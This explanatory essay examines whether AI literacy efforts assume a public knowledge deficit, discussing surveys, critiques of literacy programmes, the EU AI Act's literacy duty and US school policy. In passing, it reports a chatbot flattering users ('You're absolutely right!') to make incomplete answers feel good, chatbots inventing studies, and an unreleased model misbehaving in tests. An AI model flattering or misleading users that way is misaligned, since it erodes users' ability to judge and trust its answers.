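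Opinion since 2023 does not fit the first assumption well. YouGov found that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through three years of rapid progress and public warnings. They may have followed different news, but political loyalties probably also affected how they interpreted it.

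Concern can also grow while people still feel ignorant. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected local officials in 2022 and again in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, yet 52% of officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI. Officials did not need to master the subject before wanting rules for it, although a campaigner could fairly reply that ChatGPT had itself informed them, by showing them something no briefing had.

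The second assumption, that alarm leads to action, is weaker, because some voters expect extinction but still rank other issues higher. Repeating the warning is unlikely to be enough to make those voters act. Campaigners would have to offer a policy or a candidate that the voters think could reduce the danger.

### The duty to warn

Another reason for speaking out is that people should know about serious risks, whatever they then do. A surgeon must tell a patient about a serious risk of an operation even if the patient is certain to go ahead. If the patient understands the risk and accepts it, the surgeon has succeeded. In the discussion below the Observatory's summary, the commenter who replied argues similarly that people "have a right to know" and that nobody should decide for others what is good for them to know. The commenter knows no one who wishes they had not heard about climate change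 in the 1990s, and many who would be angry if someone had deliberately kept it from them.

A duty to warn does not depend on the deficit model, because it applies whatever the reason people are calm and whether or not the warning changes that. The duty also limits how someone may warn. A warning should leave the decision to the listener, and exaggerating the danger to get a reaction, or hiding other experts' disagreement, takes that decision away. An engineer who thinks a bridge has a 5% chance of collapsing should tell the people who cross it, and should add that a colleague puts the chance far lower.

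The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sounds like exaggeration to a reader who thinks the danger is small. But if Yudkowsky and Soares believe it, a milder title would have misled people about their view. Honesty requires them to state their conclusion at full strength and to show which steps in their argument other researchers reject, so that readers can judge those steps for themselves.

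False alarms also do harm, because they cause distress, may delay useful medicine and make people more likely to ignore the next warning. That is a reason to be accurate about probabilities, but a poor reason for silence when the possible harm is very large and the people exposed to it never agreed to the risk.

The duty to inform is strongest for those who know something that others cannot find out, such as a company that has seen an unreleased model misbehave in a test. The duty remains even when the public is very worried, because people can be anxious about AI in general and still lack the fact that would change what they do. The Cumbrian farmers already distrusted the scientists, but they still needed to know that caesium stays mobile in peat.

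## The view that concern about AI is a judgement, and the reply of those who teach AI literacy

People who want the public to trust AI more and people who want the public to fear it more both expect information to change minds. Many sociologists, education researchers and campaigners think both groups misread public concern. They see much of it as a judgement about who controls AI and who gains from it, which a person can reach without knowing how a language model works. The Cumbrian farmers similarly judged their scientific advisers by their record.

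These critics make separate arguments about what worries people, who ends up responsible for AI's harms, and who decides what an AI course should teach. People who teach AI literacy accept parts of all three, but reply that ignorance about AI does harm and that someone has to address it.

### Concerns that a lesson on AI cannot answer

In June 2026, 71% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026). A bookkeeper cannot learn from a lesson on how models work whether her employer will use AI to help her or to replace her, because that depends on the employer's plans and her bargaining power. Experts also disagree about the effect on jobs, so a teacher cannot give her a settled answer.

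In 2024, researchers led by Noortje Marres at the University of Warwick studied such concerns in a project called AI in the street, working with small groups of people in Cambridge, Coventry, Edinburgh, London and the Australian city of Logan. In most places they walked or mapped the streets together, looking for cameras, sensors and other equipment connected with AI. *Reciprocity Deficits* (Taylor, Marres and colleagues, 2025) describes what people told the researchers.

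Wing, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, tested drone delivery in Logan. Many residents were excited and ordered coffee and food. After the trial, Wing dropped small local shops from the service and signed up large chains. "They pulled out virtually overnight," said one formerly keen customer. Another resident complained that nobody had asked residents whether they wanted drones, and would have preferred spending on public transport and parks. These residents knew the service well, and their experience of it led to both the early enthusiasm and the later objection.

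In Coventry, residents looked at boxes fixed to lampposts for a trial of automated vehicles, and one said, "These boxes are not giving anything, they are just extracting." The road had a sign about number-plate recognition and a poster about the planning application, but participants felt left out because the notices gave them information but no way to respond. In Cambridge, a notice about AI cameras was at the eye level of a standing adult, where a wheelchair user could not read it.

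Taylor and colleagues call this a "reciprocity deficit", meaning that the systems collect information from people in the street, who get little in return and have no say. They place the deficit in the relationship between the public and whoever runs the equipment, rather than in the public's understanding. The team adds in the University of Warwick's *AI innovation missing the mark for local communities* that people rarely saw themselves as the ones AI was meant to benefit.

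The groups were small, and people who agree to spend an afternoon looking for sensors may be unusual, so the project cannot show how common these views are. A larger survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggests that the worry about power is widespread. It found that 84% of the UK public feared the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies before the public interest when regulating AI, as Carmi, Duarte and colleagues report in *The Real Cost of the UK's 'Free AI Training for All'* (2026).

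Accountability raises the same difficulty in a more serious form. Between 2013 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims. The system treated people without Dutch nationality, or with a second nationality, as higher risks. Mistaken demands for repayment drove thousands of carers into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal. Many scholars responded by calling for algorithms that people can inspect and understand, but a parent who faces a false debt needs someone with the power to cancel it. Stamboliev (2023), in *Proposing a Postcritical AI Literacy*, supports making algorithms understandable but argues that this mostly helps officials and experts.

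All this shows that some people would still be concerned even if they understood the technology perfectly. Facts still matter, though, because a judgement can rest on a mistake. One woman in Edinburgh said a camera at a bus stop would not help her if someone attacked her, because nobody watches the footage live. The city could check whether that is true. If someone does watch it, she has a reason to think better of the camera, though she might still object to the operator's other uses of the footage.

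The argument therefore counts against lessons that treat an objection as answered once the class understands how the machine works, but not against lessons that help people test the factual parts of their own objections. Concern of this kind also doesn't amount to rejecting AI. People in Logan suggested using drones to take meals to elderly residents, and Coventry residents thought traffic monitoring could give them quieter, less polluted streets. ai@cam's *Public dialogue on AI in local government* reports that the Cambridgeshire residents who took part were cautiously optimistic, but attached conditions and wanted to rule out some uses altogether.

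### Who has to deal with the harm

The second argument is that AI literacy programmes make individuals responsible for problems that companies and governments created. Data & Society, an American research institute, makes this argument in the proposal for a programme called AI Civics. The institute's *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era* (2026) draws on research in Atlanta by Anuli Akanegbu, who found that government and industry urged workers, most of them Black, to become AI-literate without defining the term or saying which skills employers wanted. Akanegbu calls this "strategic abstraction". Workers can never fully meet a requirement that nobody has specified, and the vagueness makes it easy to blame them if they stay unemployed.

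O'Byrne (2026), in *AI Literacy, AI Illiteracy, and the Trouble With Naming the Gap*, similarly objects to the phrase "AI illiteracy". He has studied literacy for decades, and recalls that research on how people read online began by describing good and bad readers and too often ended by labelling the bad ones as lacking. He thinks the new label hides badly designed systems and employers who push tools on staff without giving them time or support.

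Suppose a hospital buys software that sometimes suggests the wrong dose, gives its nurses a two-hour course on checking the output, and disciplines a nurse who misses an error. The course may well have prevented other errors, but using it to excuse the hospital and the software company is unjust. Teaching people to drive has not stopped governments from requiring cars to have working brakes, and an AI course need not replace regulation either. Akanegbu's research is evidence about how institutions in one city talk about training. To show that literacy programmes weaken regulation, researchers would need to find governments that did less to control AI because they had funded courses.

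The argument is stronger for people who never chose to use AI. A government that offers a job applicant only a course in prompting does nothing to protect her from unfair screening software. The objection is to teaching as a substitute for protection, so it applies even to an excellent course that does not try to change anyone's attitude.

Data & Society's alternative is to teach people how to influence decisions about AI. The institute plans to work with local partners until 2029, for instance with libraries to produce guides to how local government uses AI, and with parents and students to explain how school districts set policy and buy software. It cites workers who bargain collectively over AI and activists who use local permits to contest data centres. It says these groups first "had to understand these civic processes", so the proposal accepts that people lack some knowledge, in this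 case about permits and procurement, and sets out to supply it.

AI Civics could also burden individuals, since someone has to read the contract and attend the evening meeting. Unions, libraries and parents' groups can share that work, so the institute has good reason to emphasise collective action. The programme is too new for there to be evidence that its teaching changes any decisions.

### Who writes the syllabus

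The third argument concerns the content of courses. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, subtitle their paper "An Exercise in Power-Knowledge", a term they take from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. Foucault held that a body of knowledge not only describes the world but also determines what people can say and who has the authority to say it. Psychiatry, for example, developed together with new ways of classifying and governing people. Lund and Teel apply this idea to language models, which are trained mostly on formally published Western texts in English. A model's answer about a region's history may therefore leave out what people there know from oral tradition, and a reader who sees only the answer has no sign that anything is missing.

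Lund and Teel take a criticism of teaching from the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, whose *Pedagogy of the Oppressed* (1970) described a "banking" model in which teachers deposit knowledge in passive students. He thought this model taught people to adapt to their circumstances, whereas education should help them question and change those circumstances. Lund and Teel think most AI courses follow the banking model and produce what they call consumers, who can use AI carefully within rules that others have made. They want education to produce agents, who also understand how a system came to give the answers it does and can take part in governing it.

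The argument becomes more concrete where commercial interests are involved. In January 2026 the British government announced free AI training, which *AI Skills Boost* (Smith, 2026), an official blog post, describes as "industry-developed". Carmi and colleagues found that all 14 foundation courses came from large US organisations and trained people on those organisations' own platforms. The researchers could not find lessons on people's rights or on whether to use AI at all. Five months before the announcement, the responsible minister, Feryal Clark, had agreed with campaigners that preparing the country for AI "requires more than technical training", according to Connected by Data's *Response to Open Letter on Prioritising AI Literacy for All Citizens* (2025).

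Lund and Teel go further and say that the institutions behind AI literacy curricula are typically the ones that create AI systems, but their own examples do not support this. They examine four frameworks, from the US Department of Labor, Pennsylvania State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD, and none of these bodies is an AI company. They find little in any of the four about taking part in AI governance. If they are right, something other than a wish to sell software must explain this. Perhaps curriculum writers find it easier to test whether a student can spot an error than whether she can influence a regulator.

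An author's commercial interest is a reason to check the syllabus for omissions, which anyone can do, but it does not make the lessons false. A Google engineer may explain more accurately than a sociologist how a model learns.

Lund and Teel also make a broader claim, that all knowledge systems select and that selection is always a form of power. If so, every syllabus exercises power, including any by Lund and Teel. The claim therefore gives no reason to prefer one course to another, and as an objection to teaching it would rule out every course. It is more useful to make the narrower claim that students should be able to ask about what the syllabus omits and that more than one kind of organisation should write the lessons.

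### The case for teaching people about AI

Some people come to harm because they trust AI too much. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how long she has to appeal against an eviction, believes a wrong answer and misses the deadline. She may have sound views about technology companies and who profits from AI, but she lacks one fact, that the confident tone of an answer is no evidence that it is right.

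Product design can make this worse. In *Critical AI Literacy for the Common Good*, Ullrich and Messerschmidt (2024) noted that ChatGPT told users to consider checking important information but did not explain how. When they pointed out omissions to another chatbot, Pi, it often replied with a compliment such as "You're absolutely right!", which made an incomplete answer feel like part of a good conversation. The critics would be right to say that a better product would reduce the danger, but the tenant has to use today's products.

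Two-thirds of employees in the KPMG research admitted relying on AI output without checking it, which suggests that overtrust is common. Some of them probably knew they should check but were short of time, which a course would not change. *AI Literacy Initiatives and the Circulation of Power* (2026), from the Modern Language Association, an American scholarly body, cites a study in which people with lower AI literacy were more likely to see AI as magical. That is a correlation, but it suggests that ignorance can accompany enthusiasm as well as distrust.

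Educated and influential people can lack AI literacy too. The MLA points to false, AI-generated material in scientific reports from members of the US cabinet. Critics of literacy programmes often accept that powerful people have this gap. Jarche (2026), in *Focused on the wrong literacy*, writes that if anyone needs better AI literacy, it is Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, rather than the public. But if a prime minister can make bad decisions because he misunderstands AI, a voter or a patient can too.

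Taking part in decisions also requires some understanding. A Coventry resident who wants to object to a box on a lamppost needs to know whether it counts cars or reads their number plates, because the objections would be different. The street project's *Research Findings* concede that understanding how such systems fit together often takes a high level of technical knowledge. Davies (2026), in *Digital Skills*, calls critical data and AI literacy "a foundation for public participation".

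But not everyone needs the same knowledge. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia, in *We must act on AI literacy to protect public power*, cite the British government's decision to abandon an algorithm that set school-leavers' A-level grades during the Covid-19 pandemic. A student could see that her grade was far below what her teachers expected without understanding the algorithm, but to show that the method was unfair, she needed help from someone who understood it. A campaign can succeed if some of its members have technical knowledge, the rest can follow their explanation, and the organisation using the system has to answer questions about it.

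The reply is strongest against critics who deny that the public has anything to learn, because people will learn about AI from somewhere even if these critics refuse to teach them. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia point out that when governments and charities do not teach people about AI, technology companies do, and use the lessons to turn learners into customers. Carmi and colleagues quote a Google slide, disclosed in US court documents, about getting the company's products into schools: "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life."

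### Critical AI literacy

Critical AI literacy is an attempt to satisfy both sides. It covers how AI works and how to check its output, but also who builds a system, who gains from it and whether anyone should use it. Ullrich and Messerschmidt want people to understand AI well enough to decide where society should use it, where it can, and where it must not. Lund and Teel divide the subject into three parts: using AI for one's own purposes, questioning the assumptions behind its answers, and taking part in its governance. They treat these as parts of a single practice and say people can start with any of them, so someone can object to an AI contract without first mastering prompting.

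Ullrich and Messerschmidt describe an exercise that could open a lesson, in which a class asks a chatbot to name ten important philosophers. Six months before they wrote, a typical answer listed ten men from the Western tradition. If the user then asked for women and for thinkers from Eastern and indigenous cultures, the chatbot apologised and changed the list. The students have to explain both answers. The model learned from texts in which some names appear far more often than others, and its developers tuned it to give answers that people find plausible and pleasing. If a newer chatbot gives a more varied list at once, the class can ask who decided on the change and why.

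A teacher could then ask whether the school should use the chatbot at all to draft a reading list, mark essays or choose students for an advanced course. For each use, the class would work out who would suffer from a mistake, whether that person could discover it and appeal, and how the school would manage without the chatbot. One class might accept it for the reading list, where a teacher can easily add missing names, but refuse it for course selection. Another might accept all three uses on condition that a teacher reviews every decision. The students would also need what they learned about how the chatbot works, because a model biased towards familiar material may misjudge an original essay.

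This lesson answers the first argument by treating objections as something to examine, and the third by letting students question the tool's purpose. It does not answer the second, because however well students reason, somebody outside the classroom still has to give them a say over what the school buys.

### Whether critical AI literacy assumes a deficit of its own

Many supporters of critical AI literacy reject deficit thinking. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026), a framework for training schoolteachers, begins by criticising the habit of treating students' difficulties with new technology as "individual readiness gaps". Yet a course in critical AI literacy seems to presume that its students are not yet critical enough. Cary, Hull and colleagues (2025) warn of a "dangerous literacy gap" because courses teach people to operate AI at the expense of critical and ethical skills. This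 criticism of courses need not imply anything about people's attitudes, but it is easy to start applying the language of gaps to students instead.

Lund and Teel sometimes make that transfer. They contrast an expert who uses AI to produce knowledge with "a user with limited education" who uses it to get answers, which in their view does little to expand that person's ability to question or contest knowledge. They cite an earlier paper by Lund and others on ChatGPT and scholarly publishing, an unlikely source of evidence about people with little schooling. The residents of Logan asked who was benefiting from the drones without needing a course. Elsewhere, Lund and Teel themselves say that someone with modest technical skills can be an agent, while a skilled programmer can be merely a consumer.

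Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia's discussion of the fear of losing control of AI is a clearer case of deficit reasoning. In a 2023 British government survey they discuss, people chose the greatest risks of AI from a list of nine. The most common choice was job losses (45%), and 34% chose humans losing control of AI. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia object, fairly, that the list left out environmental damage. They also connect the available answers with "narrative traps", including an emphasis on existential risk that they attribute to marketing and lobbying, and they expect such framings to persist unless AI literacy improves. This comes close to the full deficit model, because they trace a fear they consider misguided partly to ignorance and look to education to correct it.

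Researchers who expect AI to escape human control would say that those respondents had identified the most important risk. If teachers should take a worry about jobs seriously as a judgement, they need a reason to treat a worry about control differently. One such reason would be evidence that people had picked up the idea from films and dropped it after hearing the arguments on both sides, but the survey doesn't provide any.

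People already bring critical standards to AI. The students in *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026) judged AI-generated content by eight criteria, including accuracy, completeness, fairness and ethical responsibility. At public events that Data & Society held with the New York Public Library in 2025, even people who used AI every day were uneasy about its downsides. However, people who attend a library event on AI are probably more reflective about it than most, and students may be more careful when a researcher is asking. Being critical in one way also does not guarantee being critical in another, since someone can distrust Google's motives and still believe its chatbot's advice about a rash.

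A teacher can therefore reasonably presume that many people lack a particular skill, such as checking a source or finding out what a council has bought, and can test for it. Presuming that people lack a critical attitude is riskier, because the teacher may count only her own conclusions as critical. A translator might study how companies train their models and what they pay the workers who label the data, then decide to use AI because it saves her time. Lund and Teel classify even a highly skilled user as a consumer if she treats AI purely as a productivity tool. A teacher who marked the translator down for her decision would be using the course to persuade, just as much as a company trainer who marked her down for refusing to use AI.

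The MLA suggests asking what values any AI literacy programme assumes its audience holds, and "How do we know?" A teacher of critical AI literacy could check her own course's assumptions by asking students, before the first lesson, what they would want to know before letting an AI system make a decision about them. If they already ask who profits and who can appeal, she can use the time to teach them how to get an answer.

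## What the EU literacy duty and other AI literacy programmes require

The European Union is the only jurisdiction that obliges organisations throughout the economy to work on their staff's AI literacy, according to *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface. The duty comes from Article 4 of the EU's AI Act. Lawmakers assumed that people who work with AI may know too little to use it well, but they did not try to change those people's opinions of AI. The Act does not attribute distrust of AI, or complacency about it, to ignorance, or expect training to correct these attitudes, as the deficit model would.

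### The definition and its aims

Article 3(56) of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to make "an informed deployment of AI systems" and to "gain awareness about the opportunities and risks of AI and possible harm". The definition covers providers (who develop AI systems or market them under their own name), deployers (who use them in their work) and affected persons. The Act does not define an affected person, but the term plainly includes someone on whom an organisation uses an AI system, such as a job applicant whose CV the system scores.

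Raising awareness presupposes that some people lack it, so the definition of AI literacy in Article 3(56) rests on the claim that people know too little about AI. The definition does not connect that lack of knowledge with any attitude. It leaves out trust, acceptance and fear, and it lists harm as well as opportunity. A nurse who learned how a diagnostic tool fails, or what it does well, would be more AI-literate under this definition, whether the nurse became more worried about the tool or keener on it.

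The word "deployment" leans towards using AI, and it fits affected persons badly, because a job applicant does not deploy AI systems. Recital 20, printed with the original duty in the European Union's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), has a better phrase, "informed decisions regarding AI systems", which can include a decision not to use one. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs in which EU lawmakers explain a law. They guide its interpretation but create no duties of their own.

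Recital 20 gives three aims for AI literacy: to get the greatest benefits from AI, to protect fundamental rights, health and safety, and "to enable democratic control". The third aim is hard to reconcile with the deficit model, because people who control a technology can also refuse it. But the recital provides no vote, consultation or veto for exercising that control. For affected persons, it mentions only the knowledge they need to understand how AI-assisted decisions will affect them. The Coventry residents who read the notice about number-plate cameras had some knowledge of that kind, but complained that they had no way to respond.

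Article 1 of the Act lists promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among its purposes, alongside protecting people from AI's harmful effects, and recital 20 adds that literacy measures could help to sustain innovation. A government can want more AI without believing that ignorance holds people back, and neither the definition nor the recital attributes slow uptake to the public's lack of knowledge.

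### From "a sufficient level" to "support the development"

Article 4 took effect on 2 February 2025. In its original form, it required organisations that develop or use AI to do their best to give their staff, and anyone else who operates AI systems for them, "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The organisations had to take account of what those people already knew, where they would use the systems, and on whom.

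Lawmakers never specified what level of AI literacy was sufficient. Marc Clemens, who runs a company that serves freelancers, writes in *EU AI Act Article 4* (2026) that "a training industry formed around the gap". Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* reports that in November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed to replace the duty. The Commission and the member states would have encouraged organisations to train people instead.

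The European Parliament and the member states kept a duty on organisations but weakened it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, requires organisations only to take steps "to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people as before. It adds that they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The Commission and the member states must help organisations comply, and the Commission must publish practical examples. In *EU AI Act* (2026), KI-Campus, a German provider of free AI courses, welcomed the outcome as a pragmatic adjustment.

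Clemens repeats a common summary of the change, that a duty to achieve a result became a duty to make an effort. This slightly overstates the change, because the old text already asked only for an organisation's best efforts. The old text let a regulator ask whether a bank's loan officers knew enough to do their jobs, whereas the new text lets it ask whether the bank took suitable measures. If the officers still misread the credit scores after a reasonable course, the bank has probably complied with the new text.

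Lawmakers explained the change in recital 8 of the new regulation. They still called the development of AI literacy "crucial", but gave three reasons for a lighter duty:

- Organisations had reported that a strict duty did not suit every type of provider and deployer.
- Data showed that it created extra compliance work, particularly for smaller firms.
- AI literacy should be a strategic priority for organisations whether or not the law demands it.

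The first two reasons concern employers' costs. The third is a hope about their motives, and it is hard to reconcile with the others, since a firm that already treated literacy as a priority would have found the duty easier to meet. Lawmakers did not argue that staff had learned enough or that courses had taught them nothing, and the recital does not identify the data. They also gave no reason related to how people feel about AI. The amendment is therefore evidence of a dispute about paperwork, but not evidence for or against the deficit model.

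### People the duty leaves out

The definition of AI literacy includes affected persons, but nobody has to train them. Article 4 covers an organisation's staff and other people who operate or use AI systems on its behalf. It mentions the people on whom the systems are used only as a factor to consider when planning that training. For example, a recruiter should learn how a bad ranking affects applicants, but the organisation doesn't have to teach the applicants anything.

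The European Commission's *AI Literacy – Questions & Answers* (2025) confirms this reading. It describes Article 4 as protecting affected persons "indirectly", because trained staff apply the rest of the Act properly. This is a reasonable way to protect people, but it does little for the democratic control promised in recital 20, since they cannot use the staff's knowledge to hold an employer or a ministry to account.

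Two other groups fall outside the duty. The Act does not count someone who uses AI for private purposes as a deployer, and a company that makes a chatbot must train its own staff but not its customers. Article 4 would not help the tenant who loses her appeal because she believed a chatbot about the deadline, although a literacy course could teach people not to trust AI too much.

The duty may also leave out some employees. The Commission says it covers anyone in an organisation "directly dealing with an AI system". That may not include a warehouse worker whose shifts are set by software that only her manager operates. Article 2 of the Act allows national laws and collective agreements to give workers more protection, so a union could negotiate the training that Article 4 does not give her.

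The Act relies on promotion to inform the general public, and no organisation breaks the law if the public remains unaware. Under Recital 20, the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states are represented, should support the Commission in promoting public awareness of AI's "benefits, risks, safeguards, rights and obligations".

These gaps count against the charge of deficit thinking. Officials who believed that ignorance caused public distrust would have started by educating the public, but the EU put its binding duty on organisations that had already chosen to develop or use AI. Anyone who thinks the public needs to know more about AI, whatever their reason, still has grounds to complain about the gaps.

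### How an employer would comply

For example, a German haulage company might use ChatGPT to write advertisements and another AI system to rank job applicants. Its regulator would be the Bundesnetzagentur, which also oversees Germany's telecoms and energy networks. The agency's guidance on the amended duty, *AI literacy*, sets out three steps. The Commission's answers predate the amendment, but they cover much of the same material and add detail.

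1. **Identify needs.** The company lists who uses which systems, for what purpose, and with what risks and opportunities. Five marketing employees use ChatGPT, while three recruiters and an outside contractor use the ranking system. The applicants enter the analysis here, as people whom a wrong ranking could harm.
2. **Design measures.** The company establishes that it is a deployer of both systems and a provider of neither. It then fits the training to the work. The Commission uses staff who write advertisements with ChatGPT as an example, and answers that they should know about specific risks such as hallucination, meaning false statements that a model makes up. The recruiters need to know more, including what influences a ranking, when it is likely to be wrong and how to overrule it. Telling them to read the instructions may be "ineffective and insufficient", according to the Commission.
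3. **Keep records, evaluate and update.** The company notes what each course covered, how long it lasted and who took part. It checks whether the course met its goals and repeats the training when the systems or their uses change.

The company needs no certificate, standard course or AI officer. It doesn't have to test anyone, although it would be wise to. Suppose it gives the recruiters ten old applications, four of which the system had ranked far too low. They spot one of the four mistakes before the course and two afterwards. The course has supported the development of their literacy, so the company has probably met the amended duty, but two good applicants in that sample would still be rejected. Article 4 sets no score that the recruiters must reach, but the agency's advice to evaluate should lead the company to improve the course.

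Neither authority asks the company to make its recruiters trust the ranking. A recruiter could finish the course, conclude that the company should scrap the system, and still count as successfully trained. The German guidance nevertheless promotes AI more than the Act does, presenting literacy as an "enabler" that lets organisations make full use of AI's "undisputed potential". Many people dispute that potential, including some who know a great deal about AI. But the guidance also calls the ability to "critically question" AI vital, so a company could follow it and still teach its staff when not to use AI.

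The system might rank an applicant last because she spent four years caring for a parent. The Act does not provide for her to be trained, but it gives her rights, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* sets out. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think an organisation has broken the Act can complain to the regulator, so she could complain that the recruiters were untrained. Article 86 covers decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including many hiring tools. If such a decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her fundamental rights, the company must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

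She may have to wait to use the second right, which is in Article 86. The EU has postponed the main rules for hiring tools and similar high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. The postponement does not cover Article 86, but it does cover the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk, so a company could argue that the right does not apply yet.

These rights give the applicant a claim on the organisation that rejected her, which answers part of the complaint that literacy programmes offer a course to people who need protection. But she can use the rights only if she knows they exist and suspects that software ranked her. Affected persons need this knowledge whatever they think of AI, and no one has a duty to teach it to them.

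### How authorities enforce it

National regulators called market surveillance authorities have been able to enforce Article 4 since 2 August 2026. The Act sets large fines for some breaches but leaves the penalties for neglecting AI literacy to each member state:

| Breach | Maximum fine set by the Act for a large company |
|---|---|
| Using AI for a banned purpose | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
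| Breaking certain listed duties, including transparency duties and those of companies that deploy high-risk systems | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |
| Giving a regulator false or misleading information in reply to a request | €7.5 million or 1%, whichever is higher |
| Failing to support AI literacy under Article 4 | None in the Act; national law decides |

A company that lied to a regulator about its training could therefore face a much larger fine than one that admitted to having none.

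Germany's implementing law (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) sets no fine for breaking Article 4, but it allows a fine of up to €50,000 for a company that fails to give an affected person the explanation required by Article 86. The haulage company could therefore be fined under this law for not giving the applicant an explanation, but not for failing to train the recruiter. Public bodies are exempt from both this fine and the larger ones in the Act. This matters for people who claim benefits, because a public body usually decides their case.

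A German company that ignores Article 4 still takes some risk. The Bundesnetzagentur can investigate it and has handled complaints about breaches of the Act since 29 July 2026 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The implementing law also extends Germany's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. If an untrained employee causes harm, a court could treat the missing training as a breach of the company's duty of care, so the agency advises organisations to keep good records. The Commission expects penalties to be more likely after an incident that better training could have prevented. An Irish regulator has said publicly that it would not enforce the literacy duty as a standalone matter, according to Ropes & Gray's *Five takeaways from the EU Commission's AI literacy Q&As*.

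Enforcement of this kind gives employers a stronger reason to prove that a course took place than to find out whether it worked. That will change for some of them in December 2027, when Article 26 of the Act will require companies that use high-risk systems to make sure that the staff who handle them are sufficiently trained. A breach falls within the €15 million tier. Until then, the recruiters' training depends mainly on the weaker duty in Article 4.

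### The American order and the school framework

The United States has promoted AI literacy without obliging employers to provide it. In April 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (2025). It set up a task force of cabinet secretaries and presidential advisers, announced a national AI competition for students and teachers, and directed departments to favour AI in grants for teacher training and apprenticeships. It also directed the task force to seek partnerships with "leading AI industry organizations", universities and charities to produce online lessons for schools.

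The order defines AI but not AI literacy. Its policy is to develop "an AI-ready workforce and the next generation of American AI innovators". The US government web page *AI education* describes the goal as interest and expertise in AI that will let America "maintain global dominance". The order mentions critical thinking twice but does not mention any risk or harm from AI. A student taught according to these priorities might learn to build a hiring system without considering how it affects the people it rejects.

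The order comes close to the deficit model in one sentence, which predicts that early exposure to AI "demystifies this powerful technology" and "sparks curiosity and creativity". This assumes that AI is mysterious to young people and that contact with it will make them more enthusiastic, which is also what the Tony Blair Institute hopes open days will do. The order offers no evidence for the prediction. But it doesn't describe young people as hostile to AI or blame any hostility on ignorance. Its main concern is competition with other countries, and a government can want more people with AI skills for that reason without having a theory about why people distrust AI.

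For schools, the European Union developed the AI Literacy Framework for Primary and Secondary Education with the OECD. Interface notes that it is meant for students and teachers rather than the general workforce. Lawmakers gave it a minor role in the amended duty, suggesting in recital 8 that the Commission and member states could take it into account when they help organisations with training. Its draft of May 2025 covered four areas: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. Unlike the AI Act, the draft treated attitudes as part of literacy, alongside knowledge and skills.

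A framework that lists attitudes can become persuasion if those attitudes require a favourable opinion of AI, as confidence in AI does. Curiosity about AI is compatible with almost any opinion of it. The draft also expected students to evaluate AI's benefits, risks and ethical implications, so a student who ended up opposed to AI could still meet its standard.

### American classrooms in autumn 2026

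American schools interpret AI literacy in very different ways. The New York Times' *A.I. Literacy Is the New Drivers Ed at This Newark School* (2026) reports that some teach students to write prompts for Google's Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot, while others teach them about social consequences such as fake nude images. The Associated Press' *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (2026) reports that 37 states had published guidance on AI for schools by August, but AI literacy still had no single definition.

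The Associated Press followed the school district of Charleston, South Carolina, which has 50,000 students and no state guidance to rely on. The district consulted teachers, students and parents while writing its AI policy. In focus groups, it learned that students were using AI everywhere and had taught themselves how. It then prepared a course for middle and high schools that takes students through familiar tasks, such as asking a chatbot for help with a research paper. The course shows that the chatbot's answer may include studies that do not exist, and teaches students to verify factual information.

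At a training session for Charleston's teachers, Amanda Bickerstaff, whose organisation AI for Education advises schools, asked an AI tool to draw a map of the world. It labelled Mali "Mail", Egypt "Sopth" and Libya "Africa". She recommended "the map demo" to anyone who wants to stop children from trusting such tools too much.

The executive order presents exposure to AI as a source of curiosity, while Bickerstaff uses it to reduce trust. Her demonstration follows the logic of the deficit model on a small scale. It assumes that students trust AI too much because they haven't seen it fail, and that seeing it fail will correct them. This is easier to defend than most deficit-model reasoning because anyone with an atlas can check that the AI-generated map is wrong. The attitude she wants to change is also narrow. A student can learn to doubt such a map without being told what to think about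 AI companies or the future of work.

Because the demonstration always ends in a blunder, it teaches students to distrust AI, but they need to learn to tell good output from bad. A student who later sees a newer system draw a perfect map may decide that the warning is out of date. A better exercise would mix correct and incorrect answers and reward students for telling them apart. It could also include tasks that nobody should give to a chatbot, since good AI literacy "includes knowing when not to use it", as Rebecca Winthrop of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press.

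### The texts compared

The diagnostic questions for spotting the deficit model give different results for the EU's duty, the American order and Charleston's schools.

| Question | EU literacy duty | US executive order | Charleston's schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it aim at knowledge or skill, or at an attitude? | Knowledge and skill, including awareness of harm | Skill, but also curiosity and interest in AI careers | Skill in checking, and less trust in unchecked output |
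| Does it blame an attitude on ignorance? | No | It hints at this with "demystifies", without evidence | Partly: the map demonstration assumes that students overtrust AI because they haven't seen it fail |
| Could people learn everything, keep their original view and still count as a success? | Yes | Only partly, because the order wants future AI workers and innovators | Yes for opinions about AI in general, no for trust in unchecked answers |
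| Can the audience change anything? | Not through Article 4, although anyone can complain to a regulator | Little, because officials and their partners design the programme | Yes: teachers, students and parents contributed to the policy |
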